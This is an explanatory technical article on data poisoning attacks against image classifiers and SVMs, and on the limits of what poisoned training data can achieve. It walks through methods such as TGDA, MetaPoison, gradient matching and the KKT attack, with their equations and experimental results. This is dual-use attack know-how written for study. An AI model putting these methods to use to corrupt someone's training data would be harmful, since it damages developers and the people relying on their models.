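# Data poisoning attacks on neural networks: target parameters, target features and the limits on what poisoned data can achieve

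## What is a data poisoning attack, and what can the attacker control?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds examples to a machine learning model's training set, or alters examples already in it, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The model might make more mistakes overall, or misclassify one particular photograph. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack of this kind to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. In another early attack, researchers trained a spam filter on spam messages that contained many words from ordinary mail, and the filter began to block more ordinary mail.

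Developers now train many models on material scraped from the web, which gives attackers an easy way to insert poisoned data. Lu (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, describes this weakness in LAION-5B, a very large image dataset that stores links instead of pictures. Lu drew eight random samples of 50,000 entries and found that, on average, about a third of the links had expired. Anyone who buys an expired domain can put a new picture behind the old link, and Lu cites an estimate that 60 US dollars could poison about 40,000 entries. Inserting poisoned pictures does not guarantee harm to the model, because 40,000 entries are a tiny fraction of a dataset that lists billions, and the untouched examples still influence the model.

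### Training as a balance of pushes

One model an attacker might target is the small convolutional neural network (CNN) that Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) trained to classify handwritten digits in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. They used MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 labelled images, 10,000 of them reserved for testing. The network's two convolutional layers respond to local patterns such as strokes, and a further layer condenses the result into a list of 128 numbers, the feature vector. These three layers form the feature extractor. The last layer, the linear head, computes a score for each of the ten digits as a weighted sum of the 128 features. The adjustable weights in the feature extractor and linear head are the model's parameters, written *w* when combined into one vector.

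The ten scores become ten probabilities *p* that add up to one. The loss on a single example is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct digit. It is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and about 2.3 when the correct digit gets a probability of only one in ten. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over the training set *C* as small as possible:

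$$L(C,w)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{z\in C}\ell(z;w)$$

To find them, the training program computes the gradient, a vector with one entry per parameter that gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. A point where the average gradient is zero is called a stationary point, and a step computed from that gradient leaves the parameters unchanged. Every minimum of a smooth loss is a stationary point, but a stationary point can also be a saddle, or a local minimum where the loss is far above its lowest value. For a neural network, it is usually impossible to verify that a given *w* is the true minimum, so Lu and his co-authors require only a zero gradient when they ask which parameters training could produce.

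In the linear head, each example's gradient for a digit's weights is its feature vector multiplied by the model's error on that digit. The error is the probability the model gives the digit, minus one if it is the correct digit. Suppose the model gives an image of a 7 a probability of 0.9 for "7" and 0.1 for "1". A training step on that image raises the weights for "7" in proportion to 0.1 times the features and lowers the weights for "1" by the same amount. Once training has settled, the individual examples still have nonzero gradients, but these cancel when summed.

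Each poisoned image changes the model's parameters during training, just as a clean image does. An image with very large features, or one on which the model is badly wrong, changes them more than a typical clean image, so a few such images might outweigh many clean ones. Training limits this effect, because the error on a poisoned image shrinks as the model learns to fit it.

### How much poison, and to what end

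Two measures of quantity are in use, and they are easy to confuse. The poisoning fraction, ε_d, is the size of the poison set divided by the size of the clean set. The poisoned share, λ, is the poison set as a part of all the training data, so that

$$\lambda=\frac{\varepsilon_d}{1+\varepsilon_d}$$

A poisoning fraction of 3%, measured relative to the clean data, means that poisoned examples make up about 2.9% of the whole training set. A fraction of 10% gives a share of about 9.1%. The difference is trivial for these small fractions but large for higher ones. At a fraction of 100%, there is one poisoned example for every clean one, so the share is only 50%. In an experiment with 42,000 clean MNIST images, a fraction of 3% means 1,260 poisoned images.

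Attackers have different goals. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall accuracy on test data. NIST calls this an availability attack, because a model that is wrong often enough is unusable, and notes that ordinary accuracy monitoring will usually reveal it. A drop of one percentage point might still pass for noise. A targeted attack changes the prediction on one or a few chosen test inputs and leaves the rest alone, which makes it much harder to notice. In a backdoor attack, the model misclassifies any input that carries a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. The attacker therefore needs access to both the training data and the input at the time of use.

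With unlearnable examples, the data's owner does the poisoning, slightly changing all of the data before release in the hope that nobody can train a useful model on it. The poisoned share is 100%, and the poisoning fraction is infinite because no clean data remains. Adding poisoned data to a clean set cannot reproduce this condition, because the clean examples still influence training. Results on unlearnable examples are therefore weak evidence of what a 3% attack can do. Whether they protect the data is also disputed, and *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) cites the objection of Radiya-Dixit and colleagues that this protection provides "a false sense of security".

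### What the attacker may touch and know

Most work on indiscriminate attacks allows the attacker to add examples but not to remove any. Adding examples may require only a web page that a scraper will visit, while replacing clean ones would require breaking into the developer's database. The two approaches can do similar damage when the poisoned fraction is small. In their 2023 experiments, Lu and colleagues ran one attack both ways on MNIST at a poisoning fraction of 3%. The CNN lost 9.55 percentage points of accuracy when the attacker only added images, and 9.62 when poisoned images replaced clean ones. However, they chose the clean images to discard at random, and an attacker who discarded the most informative ones might do more damage.

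Attacks also differ in whether the attacker controls the labels. In label flipping, the simplest attack, the attacker inserts examples with wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker controls the inputs but not their labels. NIST gives malware detection as a realistic case, since anyone can submit a file to a threat intelligence platform, but anti-virus software decides its label. Studies of targeted attacks mostly assume clean labels for a different reason. The problem would be trivial if the attacker could choose labels, because inserting a few copies of the target with the wrong label would be enough.

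Label flipping is a weak indiscriminate attack. In the 2022 experiments, it lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by only 0.01 points at a 3% poisoning rate. The new attack introduced in that work kept every label and altered only the images. "Clean-label" describes only the label, so the image in a clean-label attack may be unrecognisable to a person.

The usual assumptions about knowledge are generous. Lu and colleagues distinguish three grades in their 2022 paper:

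- perfect knowledge, which includes even the test data;
- knowledge of the training data, the model and the training procedure, but not of the test data;
- knowledge of the training data alone.

They assume the middle grade of attacker, as does most of the literature on neural networks. This attacker knows the architecture, has a copy of the clean training set and can simulate the developer's training run in advance. Few real attackers could do all that, and the 2023 paper lists this among its limitations. An attacker with less information can craft the poison against a substitute model and hope that it also works on the developer's model.

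Assuming that the attacker knows everything about the training run is still sensible for finding limits. If that attacker cannot reach a target, neither can one who knows less. This inference requires a proof that the target is out of reach. The failure of one particular attack is weaker evidence, because a better attack may exist.

### The two-level problem

With these assumptions the attacker's task takes a precise form. Write *P* for the poison set and *V* for a set of held-out validation images, which stand in for the test data that the attacker does not have. The attacker wants to solve

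$$\max_{P}\; L\big(V,\,w_*(P)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_*(P)\in\arg\min_{w}\,L(C\cup P,\,w)$$

The attacker chooses the poison that maximizes the loss on new images, given that the developer will then choose the parameters that minimize the loss on the mixed training data. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The same formula applies to unlearnable examples, with the clean set *C* removed from the inner problem.

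*P* is hard to optimize because it affects the outer loss only through *w*<sub>∗</sub>. If the attacker changes one pixel of a poisoned image, the loss on the validation images stays the same until the developer trains again, so a naive gradient with respect to the poison is zero. Computing the effect exactly would require a full training run for every candidate change. The 2022 attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), instead estimates the effect from second derivatives.

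Researchers also have to account for training when they score an attack. While TGDA runs, it simulates the developer's model and updates it a few steps at a time (20 by default) as the poison changes. That model's accuracy is a poor measure of the harm done, because a network trained for too few steps is inaccurate even without poison, and this inaccuracy would be wrongly attributed to the attack.

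The protocol is therefore to train a model on the clean set, record its test accuracy, finish the poison set, and then train a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together, with the same settings. The accuracy drop is the difference between the two models' test accuracies. In the 2023 experiments, every attack used the same random seed, so no attack had a luckier starting point than another. Over three runs of TGDA on the CNN, the drop varied by only about 0.01 points.

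### Parameters, features and inputs

An attacker could in principle interfere at three levels. The most direct is to overwrite the parameters. The model then uses whatever *w* the attacker picks, and no training follows that could undo the choice. This requires access to the model itself, and an attacker with that access has little need to poison the data. Researchers use this attack mainly as a point of comparison.

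At the level of features, the attacker adds feature vectors of any length and direction directly to the linear head's training data. Training then limits the attacker to parameters at which the gradients from the clean and poisoned vectors cancel, which may rule out many harmful settings of the head.

A real attacker has to supply images rather than feature vectors. Each poisoned feature vector must therefore be one that the extractor produces from some image with valid pixel values, and that image should look ordinary enough to pass inspection. If the developer trains the whole network rather than just the head, the same few images must make the gradients cancel for the extractor's parameters as well as the head's.

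*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much weaker one attack became when its poisoned images had to look more ordinary. The researchers kept the extractor fixed, trained only the head on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and allowed 3% poison. With no restriction on the pixels, the attack lowered accuracy by 29.54 points, but the poisoned images were meaningless noise with far larger values than real photographs have. When they added a penalty for straying from the clean images, the drop shrank to 2.50 points. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a much harder optimisation problem, so another method might do more damage with believable images.

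### A gap on MNIST

The gap between the top and bottom levels of control is visible even in the simplest setting. The table compares TGDA, which adds 3% poisoned data and retrains the model, with gradient-based parameter corruption (GradPC), which edits the trained parameters directly. ε_w is the size of the parameter change relative to the original parameters. All figures come from Lu and colleagues (2023), and accuracy drops are in percentage points.

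| Model on MNIST | Clean accuracy | Drop from 3% poison (ε_w of the resulting model) | Drop from direct edit, ε_w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.79 (2.45) | 22.55 |
| Fully connected network | 98.04% | 1.50 (0.55) | 20.03 |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 1.11 (0.74) | 24.78 |

For the convolutional network, poisoning did 1.11 points of damage and the direct edit did 24.78. The table shows that in all three models, 3% poison moved the parameters further from their clean values than the direct edit did, but did only a small fraction of the damage. The poison therefore did little damage because it didn't move the parameters in a harmful direction, not because it moved them too little.

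Lu writes in his thesis that the common view around 2022 was that indiscriminate poisoning is essentially harmless to deep networks. He also writes that accuracy in his experiments consistently fell by less than the attacker's budget. That is true of the MNIST figures above, but in the 2022 result for ResNet-18, a larger network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 5.54 points with the same 3% budget.

He thinks the common view was premature, because the small drops have two possible explanations. One is that TGDA is a weak attack, and a better one would find poison that does far more harm with the same 1,260 images. The other is that no poisoning at 3% could produce the harmful parameters that GradPC finds. A stronger attack at the same poisoning fraction would support the first explanation, while the second needs a proof that covers every possible poison set. Each could account for part of the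 gap.

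## How can an attacker follow gradients through training?

A poisoned image affects the held-out loss *L(V, w)* only through the retrained parameters, so an attacker who wants to improve the image step by step has to work out how those parameters change when a pixel changes.

### The derivative of a trained model

Implicit differentiation gives the answer without a new training run. Let *x* stand for the pixels of one poisoned image whose label stays fixed. At the end of training, the average gradient on the mixed data is zero:

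$$\nabla_w L(C\cup P,w_*)=0$$

If the attacker changes *x* slightly, the trained parameters *w*<sub>∗</sub> must shift until the gradient is zero again. The direct effect of the pixels on the gradient and the effect of the shift therefore cancel:

$$\nabla_x\nabla_w L(C\cup P,w_*)+\left(\frac{\partial w_*}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_w^2 L(C\cup P,w_*)=0$$

Solving for the shift, and multiplying it by the gradient of the held-out loss, gives the rate the attacker wants:

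$$\frac{dL(V,w_*)}{dx}=-\,\underbrace{\nabla_x\nabla_w L(C\cup P,w_*)}_{\text{cross derivative}}\;\underbrace{\left[\nabla_w^2 L(C\cup P,w_*)\right]^{-1}}_{\text{inverse Hessian}}\;\underbrace{\nabla_w L(V,w_*)}_{\text{held-out gradient}}$$

The held-out gradient gives the direction in parameter space that raises the loss on new images fastest. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Its inverse converts a change in the training gradient into a movement of the minimum, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less. The cross derivative measures how fast the training gradient changes with each pixel of the poisoned image. It is small for any single image because *L* averages over the whole training set.

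Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, which estimates the average of 100 numbers, one of them poisoned, and the loss on each number is half its squared distance from *w*. The Hessian is 1 and the cross derivative is −1/100, so by the formula, raising the poisoned number by 1 should raise *w* by 0.01. Recomputing the average gives the same result.

The formula holds only if the Hessian has an inverse and training has reached a stationary point. These conditions are easiest to meet when the training loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so that every stationary point is a global minimum. The early gradient attacks were all on models with convex losses.

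### One poisoned digit against a support vector machine

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) attacks a classifier that separates two classes by a boundary with a margin on either side. Training gives each example a weight. Correctly classified examples outside the margin have zero weight, those inside it or misclassified have the maximum weight, and those exactly on its edge have a weight in between. As long as no example moves from one group to another, the weights change smoothly as the poisoned image changes, and the attacker can compute how they change by solving a small system of linear equations, with about one equation per example on the margin's edge.

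The attack starts with a copy of an image from one class, labelled as the other. It moves the pixels a small fixed distance along the gradient, updates the classifier, and repeats until the held-out loss stops rising. The steps have to be small because the formula fails once an example changes group. A poorly chosen starting image may end up with zero weight, in which case the gradient vanishes and the attack stalls.

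Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of MNIST digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images and 500 validation images. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The wrong label explains only part of the rise, since the error kept climbing as the attack altered the pixels. These changes straightened the lower part of the 7 until it resembled a 1.

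A loss of ten or more points of accuracy from 1% poison is far larger than the later figures for neural networks. The training sets were tiny, though, and results varied widely between runs. Lu and colleagues ran this attack on 1s and 7s with training sets of different sizes, always with 3% poison, and found that it did less damage on the larger sets.

### Running training backwards

A neural network has too many parameters to do this calculation directly. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) attacked a CNN with more than 450,000 parameters. Its Hessian has over 200 billion entries, which take up about 800 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

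The attacker can avoid forming the matrix because the formula needs only the product of the inverse Hessian and the held-out gradient. The conjugate gradient method can find this product from a series of products between the Hessian and trial vectors, each of which requires only the difference between two gradients at slightly different parameters. This removes the memory problem, but the attacker still has to train the model almost exactly to a stationary point. Developers often stop training a network before that, and the formula may then give an inaccurate direction.

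Back-gradient optimisation drops the requirement. It treats training as a fixed number *T* of gradient steps, so that the final parameters are an explicit function of the poisoned image, and applies the chain rule to those steps in reverse. Let *u* begin as the held-out gradient at the final parameters, let *H* be the Hessian at the current step and let η be the step size. At each step backwards, the algorithm makes two updates:

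$$\text{total}\leftarrow\text{total}-\eta\,(\nabla_x\nabla_w L)\,u,\qquad u\leftarrow u-\eta\,H\,u$$

The final running total is the gradient with respect to the poisoned image. The chain rule requires the parameters from every training step, but storing them all would take too much memory for a large network. The algorithm therefore reconstructs them as it works backward by adding back what each step subtracted.

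Truncating training changes the answer in a specific way. In a direction where the loss has constant curvature *h*, the exact formula multiplies the held-out gradient by 1/*h*, while *T* steps backwards multiply it by

$$\eta\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}(1-\eta h)^k=\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^T}{h}$$

With small enough steps, this approaches 1/*h* as *T* grows. In a nearly flat direction it stays close to η*T*, however small *h* is. Backpropagating through a short stretch of training therefore underestimates how far longer training would move the parameters in such directions.

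Muñoz-González and colleagues used 60 steps against logistic regression on 1,000 MNIST images, and 60 poisoned images almost doubled the error rate. For the CNN, they used only the digits 1, 5 and 6 and added ten poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones. The CNN's error rose slightly but not significantly, while the error of logistic regression in the same setting rose from 2% to 4.3%. They called the CNN experiment a proof of concept and left systematic testing for later.

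That test came in 2022 and used the full MNIST training set with 3% poison. Back-gradient optimisation lowered the CNN's accuracy by only 0.09 points, and crafting the poison took 2,153 hours (about 90 days). Much of that time was spent producing the poisoned images one after another.

### Looking two steps ahead

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, shortened the calculation drastically. Their attack is targeted. It aims to make the trained network give one chosen test image, such as a bird, a chosen wrong label, such as "dog". Write *A(w)* for a loss that is low when the model gives the target that wrong label. The attacker simulates two training steps on the mixed data,

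$$w_1=w_0-\alpha\nabla_w L(C\cup P,w_0),\qquad w_2=w_1-\alpha\nabla_w L(C\cup P,w_1),$$

and then changes the poisoned images in the direction that lowers *A(w*<sub>2</sub>*)*.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons for following the gradient through only two steps of a training run that takes many thousands. First, they cite a proof that, under mild conditions, the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, while numerical errors grow with each step. The second reason is practical. The developer's network will start from different random parameters and train on the images in a different order, so an exact gradient for one simulated run would fit the poison too closely to that run.

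They address this by averaging over many runs. They keep 24 networks at different stages of training, compute the two-step effect on each, and update the poison with the average. Every network then trains for one more epoch, a full pass through the data, and any network that has finished training restarts from new random parameters. Poison that works on all of them is more likely to work at any stage of the developer's run.

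Huang and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and left the labels correct. The attack could shift each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255, on top of a slight recolouring. They crafted separate poison for each of ten target images and trained six new networks on each poisoned dataset. With 1% of the training images poisoned, between 40% and 90% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the network and the pair of classes. An older method, which gives poisoned images similar features to the target's in a fixed feature extractor, never succeeded when the network was trained from scratch.

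### Updating attacker and model together

TGDA, the 2022 attack by Lu and colleagues, returns to the inverse Hessian and aims at overall accuracy. It alternates between updating the attacker, who leads the Stackelberg game, and updating the simulated model, which follows. If θ stands for the attacker's own parameters and *P*<sub>θ</sub> for the poison they produce, the updates are

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\nabla_w L(C\cup P_\theta,w)\left[\nabla_w^2L(C\cup P_\theta,w)\right]^{-1}\nabla_wL(V,w)$$

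$$w\leftarrow w-\beta\,\nabla_wL(C\cup P_\theta,w)$$

The leader's update uses the formula for implicit differentiation with θ in place of the pixels, and the conjugate gradient method computes the product with the inverse Hessian. The follower's update is an ordinary training step. TGDA applies the leader's formula after only 20 follower steps, before the simulated model has fully converged, so the direction is approximate. Lu and colleagues describe TGDA as the limit of unrolling infinitely many steps.

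The parameters θ belong to a second neural network, a generator that takes a clean image and its label and returns a poisoned image. One update to the generator changes all the poisoned images, and the running time does not depend on how many the attacker wants. Before the attack, the generator is trained to reproduce clean images. This training helped the poisoned images look more like clean ones and also increased the damage. Without it, the drop for the MNIST CNN was 0.41 points instead of 1.11.

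The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points at 3% poison, with crafting time in brackets. The earlier attack is back-gradient optimisation for MNIST and an adapted MetaPoison for CIFAR-10. All results come from Lu and colleagues.

| Dataset and model | Earlier attack | TGDA |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 2.53 (27 hours) | 2.79 (1.1 hours) |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 0.37 (239 hours) | 1.50 (15 hours) |
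| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.09 (2,153 hours) | 1.11 (75 hours) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 1.13 (35 hours) | 4.29 (42 hours) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.05 (108 hours) | 5.54 (162 hours) |

TGDA did more damage in every row, by a wide margin for the neural networks. MetaPoison was at a disadvantage because its designers built it to change single predictions. The full TGDA attack required too much computation for a network as large as ResNet-18, so Lu and colleagues obtained that figure by splitting the data into eight parts and running TGDA separately on each, using eight GPUs.

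They also tried an attack that needs no derivative through training. Here the attacker maximizes the loss on the mixed training data, which the developer minimizes. The poisoned images appear directly in that loss, so its gradient with respect to them is easy to compute. But the attacker can raise the loss just by making the poisoned images hard to fit, without harming the model's performance on clean ones. The resulting poison lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 0.02 points and raised the CNN's by 0.42 points.

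### Matching gradients

The two-step calculation in MetaPoison suggests a cheaper method. Suppose the attacker looks only one training step ahead. For a small step size α, the loss on the attacker's chosen label becomes approximately

$$A(w_1)\approx A(w_0)-\alpha\,\big\langle\nabla A(w_0),\,\nabla_wL(C\cup P,w_0)\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients, which is large when they are long and point the same way. To lower *A*, the attacker therefore needs poisoned images whose training gradient points the same way as the gradient of *A*. Each training step on those images then also moves the model towards the attacker's goal.

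Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, built a targeted attack on this principle, known as gradient matching. They take one network already trained on clean data, keep its parameters fixed, and choose the poison to minimize

$$B(P)=1-\frac{\big\langle\nabla A(w),\,\sum_{z\in P}\nabla_w\ell(z;w)\big\rangle}{\big\|\nabla A(w)\big\|\,\big\|\sum_{z\in P}\nabla_w\ell(z;w)\big\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so *B* is zero when they point in the same direction. *B* doesn't depend on the gradients' lengths, which vary greatly over a training run. The attacker selects clean images that already have the desired wrong label, adds small random perturbations, and adjusts the perturbations over 250 steps to reduce *B*. The attacker repeats this from eight random starts and keeps the perturbations with the lowest *B*. The procedure doesn't simulate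 the developer's training run, and the other clean images affect the calculation only because the fixed network was trained on them.

Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradient of the whole training loss stays aligned with the gradient of *A*, and the steps are short enough, training drives the gradient of *A* to zero. The developer's model would then settle at a stationary point of the attacker's loss, though the loss there need not be low. The theorem assumes alignment almost throughout training, whereas the attack enforces it at only one parameter vector. But in a ResNet-18 they tracked, the average alignment in each epoch stayed positive with the poisoned data, while training on clean data tended to push the target away from the wrong label.

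For their main comparison, they drew ten random combinations of target and poison class and trained eight new networks on each poisoned dataset. An attack succeeded only if the network gave the target the chosen wrong label. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a limit of 16 levels per pixel, the attack on ResNet-18 succeeded 90% of the time, against 42.5% for MetaPoison. On a stricter benchmark with 100 fixed cases and a limit of 8 levels, it succeeded 45% of the time. The same poison, crafted on ResNet-18, succeeded in only 8% of cases on VGG11, a network with a different design. When they crafted the poison on six networks of three designs, the success rate on VGG11 rose to 35%.

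The attack also had to work despite data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping that developers apply to images during training. In one test, the attack succeeded every time without augmentation but only 32.5% of the time with it. When the attacker also applied random crops and flips while crafting the poison, the success rate with augmentation rose to 91.25%.

The method needs so little compute that an attack on ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs, was feasible. Crafting the poison took less than four GPU-hours, while Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 GPU-days. With 0.05% of the images poisoned and pixel changes limited to 8 levels, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch misclassified the target as intended 80% of the time.

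These success rates are not comparable with TGDA's accuracy drops. A targeted attack only has to move one image across a decision boundary, whereas lowering accuracy on MNIST by one percentage point requires about 100 more errors on the 10,000 test images. In 2022, Lu and colleagues knew of no study that had used gradient matching in an indiscriminate attack with a small share of poisoned data.

### Weak attack or impossible task

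TGDA's small drops do not rule out greater damage from the same amount of poison, because the method may miss better poison. Even for a support vector machine, the held-out loss has many local maxima as a function of the poisoned image, and gradient ascent can stop at any of them. Training a neural network can also end at many different points. The formula describes how one of these points moves when the poison changes slightly, but a new training run may end at another. If the Hessian has nearly flat directions, its inverse magnifies small errors. If it has directions of negative curvature, the simulated model is not at a minimum. Lu and colleagues cite evidence that influence functions, which use the same formula, are inaccurate for neural networks.

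Experiments by Lu and colleagues show that TGDA failed to find the best available poison even for a convex model. Against logistic regression on MNIST, TGDA lowered accuracy by 2.79 points, exactly as much as an attack designed for convex models. That was not the limit, because accuracy fell by 3.22 points when they trained logistic regression on the same amount of poison crafted against the CNN. Giving the attacker 20 updates for each training step, instead of one update for every 20 steps, also raised the drop to 3.06 points but took about ten times the computation.

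For neural networks, it is harder to tell how much of an attack's weakness comes from the optimiser. On MNIST, both back-gradient optimisation and TGDA did the least damage to the CNN. The CNN may resist poisoning better than logistic regression, but its loss is also much harder to optimise through, and either would explain the result. There is some reason to suspect the optimiser, since TGDA raised the CNN's accuracy drop from 0.09 to 1.11 points with no more poison, but this doesn't establish how much more damage a better method could do.

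An attacker searching for the most harmful poison has to find parameters that do damage and, at the same time, data that make training produce them. An attacker who picks the parameters in advance, as in the later attack Gradient Canceling, only has to find the data. Once the parameters are fixed, one can also ask whether any poison set of a given size could make the average gradient there zero.

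## How does choosing target parameters simplify the attack?

An attacker who fixes the target parameters no longer has to predict how training will respond to each change in the poison. Write *q* for the target. Training can settle at *q* only if the average gradient there, over the clean and poisoned data together, is zero. Multiplying that average by 1 + ε_d gives the condition

$$g(C)+\varepsilon_d\,g(P)=0,\qquad g(C)=\nabla_wL(C,q),\quad g(P)=\nabla_wL(P,q)$$

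This condition eliminates the full training run that the two-level problem required for every candidate poison set. The attacker computes the clean gradient *g(C)* only once, because it is a fixed vector. The poison gradient *g(P)* depends directly on the poisoned images, because *q* stays fixed when a pixel changes. To satisfy the condition, the poison gradient must point exactly opposite the clean gradient and be 1/ε_d times as long, which is about 33 times as long at a poisoning fraction of 3%.

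The model that estimates an average can again serve as an example, this time with 99 clean numbers whose mean is 0 and one poisoned number *x*. At the target *q* = 1, the clean gradient is 1, the poison gradient is 1 − *x*, and ε_d is 1/99. The condition then gives *x* = 100, which makes the average of all 100 numbers equal to the target.

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, call attacks of this kind model-targeted, as opposed to objective-driven attacks such as TGDA. They credit Mei and Zhu (2015) with the first model-targeted attack, which still relied on local gradient steps and tended to get stuck in local optima. One practical advantage of model-targeted attacks is that the attacker's goal affects only the choice of *q*, so the same procedure can lower overall accuracy or make the model fail on one group of people.

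### The KKT attack

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, based an attack on this condition and named it after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions for an optimum. They attacked two-class linear support vector machines (SVMs). In their experiments, the developer filters out examples that look anomalous before training, such as those far from the average of their class. The admissible set contains only examples that should pass the filter.

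For such a model the attacker needs just two distinct poisoned examples, one from each class, copied as often as the budget allows. The reason is that the SVM's loss on a positive example *x* inside the margin has the gradient −*x*. Many different positive examples therefore have the same total effect as equally many copies of their average. If ε<sub>+</sub> and ε<sub>−</sub> are the parts of the poisoning fraction given to the two classes, the attacker solves

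$$\min_{x_+,\,x_-}\;\big\|\,g(C)-\varepsilon_+x_++\varepsilon_-x_-\big\|^2$$

subject to both examples being admissible and lying inside the margin or on its edge. (A penalty on large weights adds another fixed term.) Once the attacker has fixed the split between the classes, the problem is convex and a standard solver finds the best pair. The attack tries several splits, seven in the experiments, and keeps the one with the highest test error.

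Knowing the target also helps the attacker get past filters that depend on the trained model. Some developers discard examples on which a model trained on all the data has a high loss. An attacker without a target can't predict which examples this filter will discard, but one with target parameters *q* can require every poisoned example to have a low loss at *q*.

Koh and colleagues call their targets decoy parameters and make them from flipped labels. They train a model on the clean data, select test examples that it fits badly, give these the opposite label, add several copies of each to the clean data and train again. The result is the decoy. (Their attacker knows the test set.) If *F* is the set of flipped examples and *w*<sub>C</sub> the model trained on clean data, then

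$$L(C,q)\le L(C,w_C)+\frac{|F|}{|C|}\,L(F,w_C)$$

The last term is likely to be small. The clean model fitted these examples badly with their true labels, so it should fit them fairly well with the opposite ones, and *F* can also be small. The decoy therefore fits the clean data almost as well as the clean model does, which makes it easier to reach. The attacker already has one set of poison that produces the decoy, *F* itself, and looks for another that fits the budget and passes the filter.

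On the Enron email dataset, adding 3% poisoned data raised the spam filter's test error from 3% to at least 22.5%, whichever of five data filters the developer used. The same group's gradient attack, which uses the inverse Hessian, reached 18.3%. The KKT attack needed 27 seconds on two processor cores to reach 17% error, while the gradient attack took 286 minutes and also used a graphics card.

This speed depends on the simple form of the SVM's gradient. For logistic regression, the same problem is not convex. More classes also make the attack harder. An attack on an SVM with *k* classes may need *k*(*k* − 1) distinct poisoned examples, or 90 for the ten digits, and there are too many ways to divide the budget among them to try them all.

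### Adding one example at a time

The attack by Suya and colleagues handles any convex loss and does not need the number of poisoned examples in advance. It starts with an empty poison set and repeats three steps:

1. Train a model *w*<sub>t</sub> on the clean data and the poison collected so far.
2. Find the admissible example on which the loss of *w*<sub>t</sub> exceeds the loss of the target by the largest amount.
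3. Add that example to the poison set.

Each new example is one that the target fits much better than the current model does, so fitting it moves the next model towards the target. The difference in step 2 also serves as a measure of distance:

$$D(w_t,q)=\max_{z}\,\big[\ell(z;w_t)-\ell(z;q)\big]$$

When *D* is close to zero, the current model does not do noticeably worse than the target on any example. For the SVM's loss, this also implies that the two parameter vectors are close.

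The convergence proof treats the attack as a game of repeated prediction. In each round the developer's model incurs a loss on the newly added example, and the model's regret is the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed parameters in hindsight. Write *J* for the loss including the penalty on large weights. After *T* rounds, at least one of the models trained along the way satisfies

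$$D(w_t,q)\le\frac{|C|\,\big[J(C,q)-J(C,w_C)\big]+\alpha(T)}{\gamma\,T}$$

Here α(*T*) is an upper bound on the regret and γ is a positive constant that depends on the target. With a convex loss whose slope is bounded and a strongly convex penalty (one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere), α(*T*) grows only like log *T*, so the distance shrinks towards zero roughly as log *T* / *T*. The abstract gives a slower rate, 1/√*T*. At either rate, the guarantee covers only targets that some training set could produce. It also implies that an attacker needs fewer poisoned examples to approach a target with a lower loss on the clean data.

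Suya and colleagues also derive a minimum number of poisoned examples. Suppose that training on the mixed data produces *q*. Then no other parameters *w* can have a lower total loss on that data. If *q* fits the clean data worse than *w* does, the poisoned examples must make up the difference, and each can contribute only a limited amount. Hence, for every *w* that fits the clean data better than *q*,

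$$|P|\;\ge\;\frac{|C|\,\big[J(C,q)-J(C,w)\big]}{\max_z\big[J(z,w)-J(z,q)\big]}$$

Any such *w* gives a valid bound. The attack produces many candidates, so the attacker can compute the bound for each intermediate model and keep the largest. However, the denominator has to be the true maximum. Suya and colleagues could compute this maximum for SVMs but only approximate it for logistic regression, for which they report no bounds.

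The table shows the attack on an SVM that separates 1s from 7s, trained on 13,007 clean images. Without poison, the SVM's accuracy was 98.9%. The lower bound applies to reproducing the model that the attack actually produced.

| Target's accuracy | Accuracy after the attack | Poisoned images used | Poisoning fraction | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94.0% | 94.6% | 1,737 | 13% | 874 |
| 88.8% | 90.2% | 5,458 | 42% | 3,850 |
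| 83.3% | 85.9% | 6,192 | 48% | 4,904 |

The attack came close to its targets, but it needed far more than 3% poison. In the first row, it used about twice the lower bound, so a more efficient attack may exist. There was less room for improvement in an experiment with census data, where the attack aimed to make an SVM misclassify one group of low-income people. It used 1,866 poisoned examples, compared with a lower bound of 1,667, and reduced accuracy on that group from 100% to 0.5%.

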